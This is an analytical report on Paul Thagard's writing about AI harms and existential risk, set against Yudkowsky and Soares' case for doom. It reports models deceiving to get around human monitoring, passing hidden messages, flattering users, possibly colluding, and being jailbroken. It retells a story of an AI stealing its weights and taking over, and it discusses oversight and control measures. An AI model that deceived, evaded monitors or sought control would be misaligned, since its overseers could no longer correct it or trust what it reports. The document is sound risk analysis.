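# Paul Thagard's Public Writing on AI Risk and Existential Threat

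## Thagard, his blog and the forecast he withdrew

Paul Thagard (born 1950 in Yorkton, Saskatchewan) is a Canadian philosopher and cognitive scientist who writes for general readers about what artificial intelligence can do, what harm it may bring and how governments should respond. He earned a doctorate in philosophy at Toronto in 1977, with a thesis on explanation and scientific inference, and a master's degree in computer science at Michigan in 1985. He is Distinguished Professor Emeritus of Philosophy at the University of Waterloo in Ontario. On his website he lists two major Canadian awards, the Molson Prize (2007) and the Killam Prize (2013).

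His best-known idea is explanatory coherence, an account of how people choose between rival explanations. Suppose someone wants to know why the planet is warming. Human energy use is one hypothesis and random fluctuation is another. Each hypothesis fits with the evidence it explains, and the two compete with each other. Together with Karsten Verbeurgt, Thagard turned this picture into a problem that a computer can work on. Take a set of elements, such as propositions or images. Link each pair that fits together by a positive constraint and each pair that clashes by a negative one, and give every constraint a weight. Then divide the elements into an accepted set *A* and a rejected set *R*. A positive constraint holds if both its elements land in the same set, and a negative constraint holds if they land in different sets. The best division is the one that maximizes

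*W(A, R)* = the sum of the weights of all constraints that hold.

On this view, a reasoner accepts the set of beliefs that fits together best, rather than moving step by step from premises to a conclusion. A later computer model, HOTCO (short for "hot coherence"), added emotion, because Thagard holds that feelings are part of how people think and decide. He has built computer models of thinking for more than 40 years, so he doesn't object to the idea of machine intelligence itself, but his view of emotion leads him to keep asking whether a machine has anything like the emotions that make people care about each other.

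### The blog and the manuscript

Thagard writes a blog for *Psychology Today* called Hot Thought, which is also the title of his 2006 book on emotion and thinking. The blog dates back to at least November 2010, when he posted a reply to Stephen Hawking's claim that philosophy is dead. He cites that post in his *Notes for Chapter 1* (2025).

The posts were not available for this report, so this account relies on his books, especially the draft of his next one, *AI Boom or Doom?*, dated 7 January 2026. In the acknowledgments he writes that he has recycled some material from Hot Thought, but he does not say which passages. The draft is therefore good evidence of his views but does not reliably show what he posted or when.

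The public file of the draft runs to 79 pages and contains the table of contents, the preface and the first two of ten chapters. These chapters cover what philosophy has to do with AI and whether a chatbot can know anything. The file gives only section titles for the chapters on superintelligence, on ethics and risks, and on regulation. MIT Press will publish the book as *Boom or Doom?*. The Australian listing gives a publication date of 16 February 2027 and a length of 318 pages, while a bookseller's page gives the date as 2 February. The finished text may differ from the draft.

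### Some terms

Thagard uses "generative AI" to mean models such as ChatGPT that learn from large amounts of data and produce text, images or other content not in that data. He prefers the phrase to "large language model", which he finds misleading because the systems also handle pictures and sounds, and to "frontier model", because the frontier keeps moving.

Superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term, and Quillette (2024) outlines his argument that once machines can out-think people, further gains will come very fast. The first superintelligence would then have a decisive advantage over everyone else, its goals might differ from humanity's, and the default outcome would very likely be doom.

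That outcome is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm that need not kill everyone. Thagard takes seriously the possibility that a miscalculation by military AI could start a nuclear war, which would be a catastrophe. He calls it far-fetched that people would survive as the slaves of machines, which would count as existential even if nobody died.

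### Report cards for machines

Before ChatGPT, Thagard's main statement on AI was *Bots and Beasts*, which MIT Press published on 19 October 2021. The book compares machines, humans and other animals by a common measure. In the preface, Thagard argues that human intelligence is more than IQ because it includes deciding, learning and creating, and he uses such features to draw up "report cards" for computers and animals. According to the publisher's description, he uses twenty features, and the machines he assesses include IBM's Watson, which had beaten human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the game-playing program AlphaZero, virtual assistants and self-driving cars. The animals include octopuses, bees, dogs, dolphins and chimpanzees.

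Besides the features, Thagard looked at the mental mechanisms that support intelligence. In the 2026 draft, he recalls benchmarks that included using images, concepts, rules, analogies, emotions and language, as well as intentional action and consciousness. All the leading AI models got low ratings. A machine as impressive as Watson could do poorly on such a report card because winning a quiz is one skill, and the benchmarks also covered emotions, intentional action and consciousness.

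The last two chapters turn to morals. Thagard's ethics starts from vital needs, the things people must have in order to live and function, and the book recommends policies meant to keep AI in the service of those needs. To see what others were proposing, he sorted existing codes of AI ethics under four values familiar from medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. He began with the Asilomar principles, a well-known list from 2017. Thagard's online *Supplement to Bots and Beasts, ch. 8* (2020) extends the exercise to eight more proposals, from bodies such as the European Commission, Google, Microsoft and the engineers' association IEEE, with 68 principles between them. By his count 42 concern avoiding harm and 36 doing good, against 15 for justice and 14 for autonomy. (A principle can fall under several values, so the figures add up to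 more than 68.)

Thagard's sorting depends in places on his own judgment. Google had published seven principles and a list of four applications it would not pursue, and Thagard counted those four as principles too, which raises the count for avoiding harm. Still, the gap between 42 and 14 is too wide for such choices to explain. The codes of that period dealt mostly with benefits and harms, and much less with people's freedom or fair treatment. His scheme had no separate category for danger to the whole species, which would have to go under nonmaleficence along with every smaller harm.

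### Centuries, then thirteen months

Thagard also concluded in *Bots and Beasts* that filling in the gaps in AI performance would likely take centuries rather than decades. According to his notes, the forecast is on page 90, the last page of the chapter on machines. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, thirteen months after the book came out.

On the first page of the new book's opening chapter, Thagard writes, "I have never been so wrong so fast." He says that ChatGPT astonished him with well-written and often insightful answers to hard questions, though some were just wrong, and that its successor a few months later was dramatically better. He calls his old evaluation obsolete. He writes that he would be greatly relieved to learn that AI's achievements were hype from technology companies, but his own experiments and other people's tests have convinced him that AI is becoming capable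 of causing great harm.

Language was the first benchmark that AI met. Thagard calls the original ChatGPT the first program he has seen that convincingly passes the Turing Test, in which a judge must tell from conversation alone whether the other party is a person or a computer. He lists feats that no single human could match, including passing the American medical and bar examinations, translating between English and a hundred other languages, and writing code in dozens of programming languages. AI has largely met the benchmark for images too, since the models can both interpret and generate them. To test concepts, he asked ChatGPT to analyze the concept of explanation, and it readily produced five standard examples, five typical features and five explanatory uses, which he thinks most people would have to work hard to equal. The chapters now public contain no comparable test of analogy.

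Thagard spends the most effort on causal reasoning, where critics had said the new models must fail. In 2023 the linguist Noam Chomsky and two colleagues argued that such programs can describe and predict but cannot explain, and gave the example of an apple falling from an open hand. Thagard tested ChatGPT 4 on this example, asking what happens when the hand opens, what would have happened had it stayed closed, and what would happen without gravity. It answered correctly each time, and its answers were comparable to those of his son Adam, an engineer, whom he asked the same questions.

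He did something similar with a finding by the psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues. In their experiments, young children work out which objects are "blickets" by noticing which ones set off a machine, whatever their color or shape. Google's model LaMDA had failed the task. Thagard renamed the blickets "goobles" so that ChatGPT could not look up the published answer, and it solved the problem at once. He attributes the earlier failure to a model that is now out of date, a criticism that could also be made of his own report cards.

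These trials were informal, since one person typed a few questions and judged the replies himself. Changing "blicket" to "gooble" disguises the word but keeps the structure of the puzzle, which had been in print since 2000. Thagard also gives some weight to ChatGPT's account of how it solved the problem, although he concedes in the same chapter that models can generate misleading explanations of their reasoning, and that the real basis of their answers is hidden in a huge number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). All this is weak evidence of how well ChatGPT reasons about causes, but it is more than enough to refute his old forecast, because a few clear cases can disprove a claim that something will take centuries.

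### What is left on the list

Thagard keeps some of the old low marks in the draft. He says that generative AI can only fake emotions and that current models lack consciousness and bodily know-how. ChatGPT can explain how to milk a cow or clear a drain, but it cannot do either, and he doubts that connecting it to a robot will soon give it the dexterity to pull gently on an udder. Intentional action falls in between, since he describes the "agentic" systems of 2025 as able to act on the world and change it. A smaller gap is that the machines lack the sense of time animals get from brain cells that track short intervals, though he thinks they manage well enough with clocks.

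He thinks a machine could have knowledge and intelligence despite these gaps. People know how to skate and form grammatical sentences without being aware of what they know, so he argues that a machine could know things without being aware of anything.

The benchmarks that AI has met can be tested by observing a program's behavior, such as whether it can translate or say what would happen to an apple without gravity. Behavior doesn't settle whether a program feels anything, and one that writes a moving poem about grief may still feel none, as Thagard believes. His remaining claims about emotion and consciousness are therefore less likely to be suddenly refuted than his claim about language was, but partly because it is much harder to say what would count against them. His claim about dexterity is easier to test, since anyone can watch a robot try to milk a cow.

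### How much the error should count

The techniques behind ChatGPT were publicly known in 2021. According to the draft's timeline, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design ChatGPT uses, in 2017, and OpenAI built the first GPT on it in 2018. Thagard did not foresee how much more the method could do with more data and computing power.

In the opening chapter he calls his evaluation obsolete but does not otherwise say why he missed it. His method suggests a reason, because listing abilities one by one on a report card makes it easy to assume that engineers will have to supply them one by one, each through something like the mechanism people use. Generative AI instead began to close several gaps at once, by means quite unlike the human ones. As Thagard explains in the second chapter, transformers turn words, images and sounds into vectors (ordered lists of numbers), and training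 on a large part of the web lets them handle almost any topic.

This should make readers wary of Thagard's dates for what machines will be able to do. He still makes such forecasts, though he now mostly predicts faster progress. He writes that he would not be surprised if, within a few years, AI matched people at everyday common sense and outdid nearly everyone at scientific reasoning. Yet he places in "the remote future" the possibility that a conscious AI might claim rights or demand a vote, which is the sort of judgment he got wrong before. It would be a mistake to correct all his dates in one direction, since someone who badly underestimated the pace of progress may overestimate it next time. It is more sensible to give his dates little weight in themselves and look at the reasons he offers for them.

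Thagard's withdrawal of his forecast does not weaken his account of harms that are already visible, or his case for regulation so far as it rests on those harms. His doubts about extinction and machine rule are more vulnerable. When he thought human-level AI was centuries away, the timing alone was a reason to call machine rule far-fetched. He abandoned that timeline after November 2022 but still considers machine rule far-fetched, so he now needs other reasons for that view.

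## Dangers to work, relationships and democracy after ChatGPT

Most of the harms Thagard already sees in AI are harms to human needs. In the 2026 draft he names three psychological needs (competence, relatedness and autonomy). His notes cite a 2017 book on self-determination theory by the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci. Competence is feeling able to do things well. Relatedness is connection with other people, and Thagard's examples are romance, family and friendship. In Ryan and Deci's theory, autonomy means acting from one's own values and choices rather than under pressure, though Thagard describes it more simply as freedom.

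Thagard's account of needs can be used as a test for any use of AI, though he doesn't formally present it as one. The test is whose competence, relatedness or autonomy the technology raises or lowers. The answer can differ from what people earn or lose, and from what they say they want, since someone may want another hour on the phone and come away just as lonely. The draft's opening chapter gives no rule for trading one need against another, or one person's needs against someone else's. The test is therefore more useful for identifying the kind of harm a technology does than for deciding whether that harm is worth accepting.

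### The customer service agent

Thagard sees AI as a threat to people's sense of competence, much of which comes from what they achieve at work. His first example is the hundreds of customer service agents who have lost their jobs to chatbots. He also cites software engineers, who find ChatGPT useful but worry that it will make their skills obsolete. He includes managers because AI is learning to predict trends and outcomes.

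Suppose a telephone company replaces a support agent of six years with a chatbot. She can tell within seconds whether a caller is confused or furious, and she knows the faults that the official script leaves out. Under the needs test, a monthly payment equal to her old salary would not fully compensate her, because she has lost more than income. Nobody now brings her problems that she knows how to solve, and she no longer has the colleagues on her shift. If she must take whatever job comes next, she also loses some say over her own life.

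The same test could favor the chatbot. Some support work is just reading out a script under time pressure, which does little for anyone's competence or autonomy. An agent who leaves it for more skilled work gains even at the same pay. Whether agents benefit therefore depends a good deal on which jobs they move to. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026), the workforce data firm Revelio Labs examined these moves in middle-income countries. Of the call-center workers who moved to other jobs, only 10.8 percent reached technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay rises by 7 to 13 percent. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

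### Jobs that never open

Thagard wrote about lay-offs in the hundreds, but there are now figures for the whole call-center industry. Revelio Labs estimates that global call-center employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight show a fall from the year before. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. That timing is weak evidence that chatbots caused the decline, but the firm's comparison with other office work in middle-income countries is stronger evidence. Employment in the two used to rise and fall together there. After ChatGPT, call-center employment stalled or fell while other office work kept growing, which a general slump would not explain.

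Other reports describe growth. J.C. Punongbayan writes in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) that Philippine outsourcing is still expanding, after employing about 1.9 million people in 2025. Earlier in 2026, Rogelberg reported in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that overseas call centers were still adding jobs, and quoted the economist Torsten Slok, who thinks AI is fueling the industry's growth. The sources conflict partly because they count different things. The Philippine total includes information technology and other business services as well as call centers, and one country can gain work while the world total shrinks. But Revelio Labs also finds weakness across middle-income countries, so definitions may not explain the whole conflict.

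*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarizes a November 2026 report on American white-collar work as a whole by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The researchers estimate that if white-collar employment had followed its 2005 to 2019 growth trend, there would be about 33.4 million jobs. There are about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million, or 4.5 percent. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to a lack of hiring rather than to lay-offs. They caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree may explain part of it.

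Payroll data help to separate AI from those other causes. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. They found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers held steady. They controlled for shocks to whole firms, so company-wide cutbacks caused by higher borrowing costs should not produce this result. The losses are concentrated in occupations where AI does the work instead of helping a person do it, and the pattern remains when technology firms are excluded. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that new graduates from the most exposed college majors have initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower, partly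 because they move into lower-paying sectors.

So Thagard's worry about jobs has held up, though his example needs changing. The typical loser in these figures is a 23-year-old who never gets a first job, not a veteran whose skill a chatbot has made worthless. Lost income is a poor measure of her harm because she had no salary to lose. The needs test works better because beginners become competent by doing beginners' work, and she has no chance to start. Irwin and Brown note that the economist Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, also wants policymakers to put full employment ahead of cash payments. His stated reason is closer to autonomy than to competence. He argues that workers with several job offers can demand better wages and conditions.

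### Companions

Programs that people use as company, such as "AI girlfriends", threaten relatedness. Thagard argues that young people's relationships have already suffered because they spend more time with their phones than with each other. He thinks that turning to a chatbot to relieve loneliness takes them further from human connection.

He offers this as an observation, and his notes to the chapter cite no study of companion programs. The claim needs such a study because a chatbot's effect depends on what it replaces. A user who would otherwise have called a friend loses a real connection, but one who would have spent the evening alone may lose nothing, and a shy person might even use the chatbot for practice. Researchers would have to follow users over months and record how much they see of other people to tell these cases apart.

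No survey would settle the philosophical question of whether relatedness requires someone who actually cares. If it does, and AI only fakes its emotions, as Thagard believes, then a companion program can't meet the need however comforting it is, and a contented user is mistaken about what he has. But Ryan and Deci's needs are psychological, so one could reply that what counts is whether a person feels cared for, in which case a good enough fake would meet at least part of the need. Thagard's phrase "real human connection" suggests that he would reject this reply, and most people who learned that a friend had spent years pretending to care would probably side with him.

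### Errors, lies and propaganda

Thagard lists disinformation, autonomous weapons, and the use of AI by evil leaders in government and business as dangers to autonomy. The weapons fit this category awkwardly because they threaten people's lives, not only their freedom. Disinformation fits better because a voter who acts on a planted lie serves the purposes of whoever planted it while believing that the choice is her own.

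Thagard separates misinformation, which is false or misleading whatever the motive, from disinformation, which people spread knowing it is false. He encountered unintentional misinformation when his son Adam asked an early ChatGPT who Paul Thagard was and it wrongly answered that he played guitar in a band called Rattlesnake Choir. He dislikes calling such mistakes "hallucinations" because people are not usually to blame for hallucinating but can be to blame for false beliefs when they should have known better. He calls an error rate of 3 percent "pretty good" but considers a model with a rate of 20 percent too unreliable to count as knowing things. The estimates he cites for models from 2023 to 2025 include some below 3 percent and some above 20 percent.

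The danger to democracy, however, depends less on a model's error rate than on what the model will do for someone who wants to deceive, because a few well-placed lies about an election do more damage than scattered mistakes about guitarists. Thagard is pessimistic about preventing this. Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but users soon find wording that gets around the refusals, and he concludes that "every guardrail has a jailbreak". He also recalls that in July 2025 Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted a pro-Hitler diatribe on the social network X.

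To show that machine-made propaganda works, he cites an experiment that predates ChatGPT. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, took six articles from covert campaigns that investigators had linked to Iran or Russia. They gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, a sentence or two from each, along with three unrelated articles as a guide to style, and had it write its own versions. In December 2021 they asked 8,221 American adults whether they agreed with various claims, for example that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. Among people who had read nothing on the topic, 24.4 percent agreed. Agreement rose to 47.4 percent after the original propaganda and 43.5 percent after GPT-3's version, so GPT-3's version raised agreement about five-sixths as much as the original did. When a fluent English speaker improved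 the instructions and picked the best of three outputs, agreement reached 52.7 percent, higher than for the original.

Participants in the experiment read the article as part of a survey and answered questions immediately afterwards. Real propaganda has to find readers first, and the experiment does not show how long the effect lasts. AI clearly makes propaganda cheaper to produce. *Generative propaganda* (2025) examines DC Weekly, a website in a state-backed disinformation campaign, before and after its operators adopted AI tools, which helped them publish more articles on a wider range of topics.

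### Persuasion in both directions

Thagard also cites two hopeful studies from 2024. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that dialogues with AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues found that AI can help people with diverse views reach common ground when they deliberate about politics.

Later work suggests that the help and the harm come largely from the same source. Rand also co-wrote *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 models, most of which were instructed to argue for a set position. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after,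 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. Talking with GPT-4o moved opinion 41 percent more than reading a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of those conversations remained.

The study also shows what makes a model persuasive. Tailoring messages to the individual, which many people fear, added less than half a point on average. Using ten times more computing power in training added about 1.6 points. Telling the model to fill its case with facts and evidence raised the average shift from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Another effective method was to have the model draft at least a dozen replies at each turn and send the one that a second model, trained on earlier conversations, predicted would be most persuasive. This raised a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to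 about 9, level with a much larger commercial one, so a propagandist doesn't need the most advanced AI.

Hackenburg and colleagues then checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. For Thagard's purposes, this matters more than the size of the shifts, because persuasion reduces a person's autonomy when it relies on invented evidence. Someone persuaded by good evidence loses no autonomy and may gain some, but she can't tell from the conversation alone whether the evidence is real.

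The evidence thus supports both his fear and his hope. A model that patiently supplies facts can help counter a conspiracy theory, but it can be just as useful for spreading one if it supplies claims that only look factual. Which it does depends largely on who instructs it and what they want. None of these experiments measured votes, so they show that AI can change opinions but not how much it has affected an election.

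### The benefits he grants

Thagard also sees large benefits in AI and does not want the threats to obscure them. He writes that many new companies are working to improve medicine and education and to address climate change. He notes that generative AI can tutor students in mathematics, science and history, and he expects that robots running on it could do valuable work in healthcare. He uses ChatGPT and Grok in his own research on topics including musical consciousness and the mind-body problem, but he checks their factual claims and does not use their sentences.

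The needs test applies to these benefits too. A tutor that patiently explains fractions for the tenth time builds a child's competence, and medicine that keeps people well protects their ability to do almost anything else. But Thagard also lists the atrophy of critical thinking among the risks of AI, and a pupil who lets the tutor do her homework weakens her critical thinking and doesn't learn the material. Similarly, AI may help to cut emissions, but he counts environmental damage from the models' huge demand for energy among the worst outcomes, alongside nuclear war.

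## Why he calls extinction and machine rule far-fetched

The worst outcomes Thagard finds credible are nuclear war and environmental damage, not rule by machines or human extinction. In the preface to the 2026 draft, he recalls asking an AI model in 2023 for a poem about artificial intelligence. The poem included a couplet about whether people are the shepherds or the sheep. He calls the prospect of "sheeplike slaves herded by machine overlords" an extreme worry and complete extinction a more extreme one, and he describes both prospects as "far-fetched."

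He gives no probability, and in other passages he seems to take the danger more seriously. He rejects the labels "doomer", for someone who believes that AI will inevitably destroy humanity, and "boomer", for someone who sees it as overwhelmingly beneficial. But denying that doom is inevitable is a much weaker claim than calling it far-fetched. At the end of the opening chapter, he warns that some technology magnates, including Elon Musk, would hand control of the world to superintelligent machines "incapable of caring about people". He adds that humans still control whether AI brings doom to the species.

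### Disaster without a hostile machine

Thagard calls these two outcomes "AIpocalypse". He thinks miscalculations by AI models in competing countries could start the war. He considers both outcomes more plausible than a future in which AI controls human life so completely that people survive only as slaves.

He doesn't spell out the steps, but an invented case can illustrate them. Two rival governments each use an AI model to interpret satellite and radar data. One model mistakes a military exercise for preparations to attack and recommends a higher state of alert. The other country's model detects the alert and recommends that its own government do the same. Within an hour, two leaders are deciding whether to launch, based on advice that neither has time to check. Neither model has goals of its own, and people made every choice that mattered when they built the weapons, relied on the models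 and left themselves an hour to decide. The environmental damage from AI's energy use also depends on human decisions. Companies choose to build data centers, and utilities and governments choose how to power them, while the models do only what their users ask.

This is a good reason to rank nuclear war above enslavement, since the weapons, the rivalries and the error-prone models already exist. Grouping environmental damage with war is odd, because the damage builds up slowly and people can reduce it by changing the source of power. Thagard's evidence for either is thin. For the "AIpocalypse", his notes cite only a 2023 post by Tam Hunt on the blogging site Medium. The ranking also doesn't show that machine rule is far-fetched, since it could be less likely than nuclear war and still likely enough to worry about.

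### The argument that everyone dies

The best-known case for the opposite view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. The public chapters of Thagard's draft do not discuss the book. Kraus (2025) sets out the book's reasoning in a review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

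Yudkowsky and Soares argue that somebody will eventually build superintelligence. Companies are trying to, they stand to profit, and they can use AI to speed up their research. No law of physics keeps silicon minds below the level of biological ones. They also argue that the builders will not understand what they have made. Engineers run a training process that adjusts billions of parameters until the model performs well, rather than writing its behavior line by line. Nobody can tell from those parameters what the model will do, much as parents can't predict a child's behavior from its DNA.

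The model will still have goals, in the modest sense that a chess program "wants" to win. The chess program protects its queen because that reliably helps it win, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that training any system to succeed produces the same kind of persistence. The model's goals are unlikely to be the ones its makers intended. Evolution favored people who survived and reproduced, and people ended up craving ice cream. Similarly, a model trained to be helpful could acquire strange goals that appear only in new circumstances.

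According to The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book is convincing that a superintelligence would not need to hate people to kill them. Most things it might do would kill people as a side effect, for instance by using up the oxygen or giving off too much heat. It might also make sure that nobody could build a rival.

Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence as surely as a cavalry regiment from 1825 would lose to a modern army, because it could think thousands of times faster than people and copy itself in minutes. They illustrate this with the story of Sable, an AI that steals its own weights, runs an unmonitored copy, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but the first real failure with a superintelligence would leave nobody to learn from it. They therefore want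 governments to stop the research altogether. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

### What the reviewers dispute

The claim that humanity gets only one try has drawn the most criticism. In *More Was Possible*, Collier argues that it depends on a sudden jump in ability. If AI improves continuously, even quickly, researchers can practice on weaker systems that resemble the dangerous ones. She points out that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between a village idiot's level and Einstein's, but it has spent plenty of time there. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments do not depend on a fast jump.

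Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares, in their online supplement, also argue that an AI that people can test safely operates under different conditions from one that could kill everyone. They compare trusting the tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it worked on Earth. Kraus objects that they never explain why the two conditions should differ so sharply. Their argument still has some force, because an ability that grows smoothly can reach a dangerous level, and a machine may behave differently once it could defeat humans. This is a reason to distrust the tests, but it is far from showing that they are useless.

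Slow progress does not rule out disaster either. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) thinks humanity could gradually lose its power and go extinct without any rogue machine, and that complete disempowerment and extinction, whether fast or slow, could be more likely than not.

Another objection, from the reviewer for The Argument, is that Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend the assumption that a superintelligence must have long-term goals of its own. Many people imagine a much better ChatGPT that answers questions and has no further goals. MIRI answers that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, and that the leading companies are deliberately building systems that do this. The reviewer accepts the point about the companies, which already sell agents that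 act on their own.

It is less certain that those goals would be alien. Kraus observes that no engineer supervised evolution, paused it to check its progress, or devised tests for it. Collier adds that today's models learn from human writing and that their misbehavior so far has had recognizable causes. For example, chatbots flatter people because flattery keeps users coming back to the product. Companies have also made outright hostility very rare since 2023, when Microsoft's chatbot, using the persona Sydney, sent jealous, angry messages to a journalist. Still, she agrees that the techniques that fixed this may not work on far more capable systems.

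Kraus also doubts that a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with human interests, would necessarily win. Tighter security could stop it from stealing its weights, and cheap models could read its messages for signs of a plot. It might also face billions of other AI agents. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that those agents could collude and leave people out. The Argument's reviewer doubts that humans could contain a superintelligence, comparing their plans to a cookie raid by five-year-olds who have no idea what their parents will notice. And people already run AI-written code without reading it, so they might not follow even a perfect plan.

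Kraus makes a stronger case about the world around Sable. In the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, yet its makers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. In the real world, outside evaluators were already reviewing a leading company's safety claims by October 2026.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject the whole style of argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complaining that nothing could count as evidence against it. Collier similarly notes that Yudkowsky's conclusions have not changed since 2008, although the technology has changed completely. But she also says she is seriously worried about superintelligent AI. Kraus thinks even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high, and The Argument's reviewer wants nobody to build superintelligence. They mostly dispute how certain doom is, so their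 criticism gives little support to anyone who calls it far-fetched.

### Putting a number on it

People in this debate often state their P(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the estimate by asking how humanity might survive. They identify four main ways, and raise a difficulty for each:

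- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. The money and talent now going into AI, and its recent progress, count against this. Millions of AIs no smarter than people could also be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and many weapons.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research. Each developer would profit by continuing, however, and one that stopped would still face the risks its rivals create.
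- Alignment: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity. Competition for resources, and people's own plans to control AI, make a conflict of goals likely.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any AI that would destroy them. Small risks add up, since the period in question is a few thousand years. To take an invented figure, a system with a 0.1 percent chance of failing each year has a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in a thousand years.

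Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail. Call them *T*, *C*, *A* and *O*, in the order of the list. Then

P(doom) = P(*T* fails) × P(*C* fails, given that *T* failed) × P(*A* fails, given that *T* and *C* failed) × P(*O* fails, given that *T*, *C* and *A* failed).

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four safeguards has a 50 percent chance of failing, given that the earlier ones failed. The chance that all four fail is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or about 6 percent. If each has a 90 percent chance of failing, the result is about 66 percent, and if each has a 10 percent chance, it is one in ten thousand. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also imagine someone who has most faith in alignment and gives the four safeguards chances of success of 10, 20, 50 and 40 percent. That person's P(doom) is 21.6 percent.

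The result depends on the accuracy of the estimates, and it is easy to forget that these are conditional probabilities. The chance that oversight works has to be estimated for an extremely powerful AI that already has destructive goals, and it may be far lower than for a present-day chatbot.

The answer also depends on what counts as doom. Cappelen and colleagues include extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They exclude a world in which AI holds political control but people keep a good deal of personal freedom. By this definition, the nuclear war that Thagard fears could count as doom if its effects lasted long enough, and he writes that automated war could destroy most of human civilization. A technical plateau might not prevent such a war, since an unreliable model and a frightened government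 would be enough to start one.

### Which safeguard his doubt relies on

The claim that doom is far-fetched depends on at least one safeguard being very reliable, or several being fairly good. If "far-fetched" means a chance below 1 percent, for example, and the four safeguards are equally good, each must have about a 68 percent chance of working after the earlier ones have failed. Thagard does not say in the public chapters which safeguard he has in mind, but he makes remarks there that are relevant to all four.

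Thagard has withdrawn his forecast that human-level AI was centuries away, so he can no longer rely much on a technical plateau as a reason to call these outcomes far-fetched. Alignment is hardly a better reason if superintelligent machines would be incapable of caring about people. He does not argue that a machine without emotions would have no ambition to rule, and the example of the chess program suggests that a machine can pursue a goal relentlessly without feeling anything.

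His remarks on deception also make oversight look doubtful. In the second chapter, he considers whether a chatbot's falsehoods prevent it from knowing anything. He reports that computational experiments have found that larger models can deceive, though their designers did not intend this, and that the most advanced models can use deception to get around human monitoring. His notes cite three works on the subject from 2024, including a survey of examples and possible remedies. Thagard concludes that people should judge what AI models tell them as critically as they judge politicians and salespeople. That advice is less useful to an overseer whose checks a machine can evade than to a reader who wants to check a fact. Thagard himself lists losing control of AI among the risks.

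Elsewhere in the chapter, he asks whether ChatGPT and rival models could conspire against human dominance, and calls the prospect scary. There is early evidence that models can at least pass hidden messages. The Argument's reviewer describes one AI conveying its favorite animal to another through a seemingly ordinary sequence of numbers.

That leaves human decisions, including a possible ban, and Thagard writes that people and their governments can still choose between doom and boom. This resembles what *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) calls the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, one of three common arguments against taking existential risk seriously. If he relies on this argument, he considers extinction far-fetched only as long as people use the control they have. Yet he also notes that more than 33,000 people signed a March 2023 open letter asking for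 a pause of at least six months in training powerful systems, and that the companies went ahead at full speed.

Evidence about current models supports him for now. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

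Of the protections described in the survival stories, the main one at present is that AI isn't yet powerful enough to cause extinction. That protection weakens as models become more capable, which Thagard expects them to do. Any lasting doubt about extinction therefore has to rest on alignment, oversight or a ban, and METR's review gives little reason to rely on alignment or oversight as they now stand.

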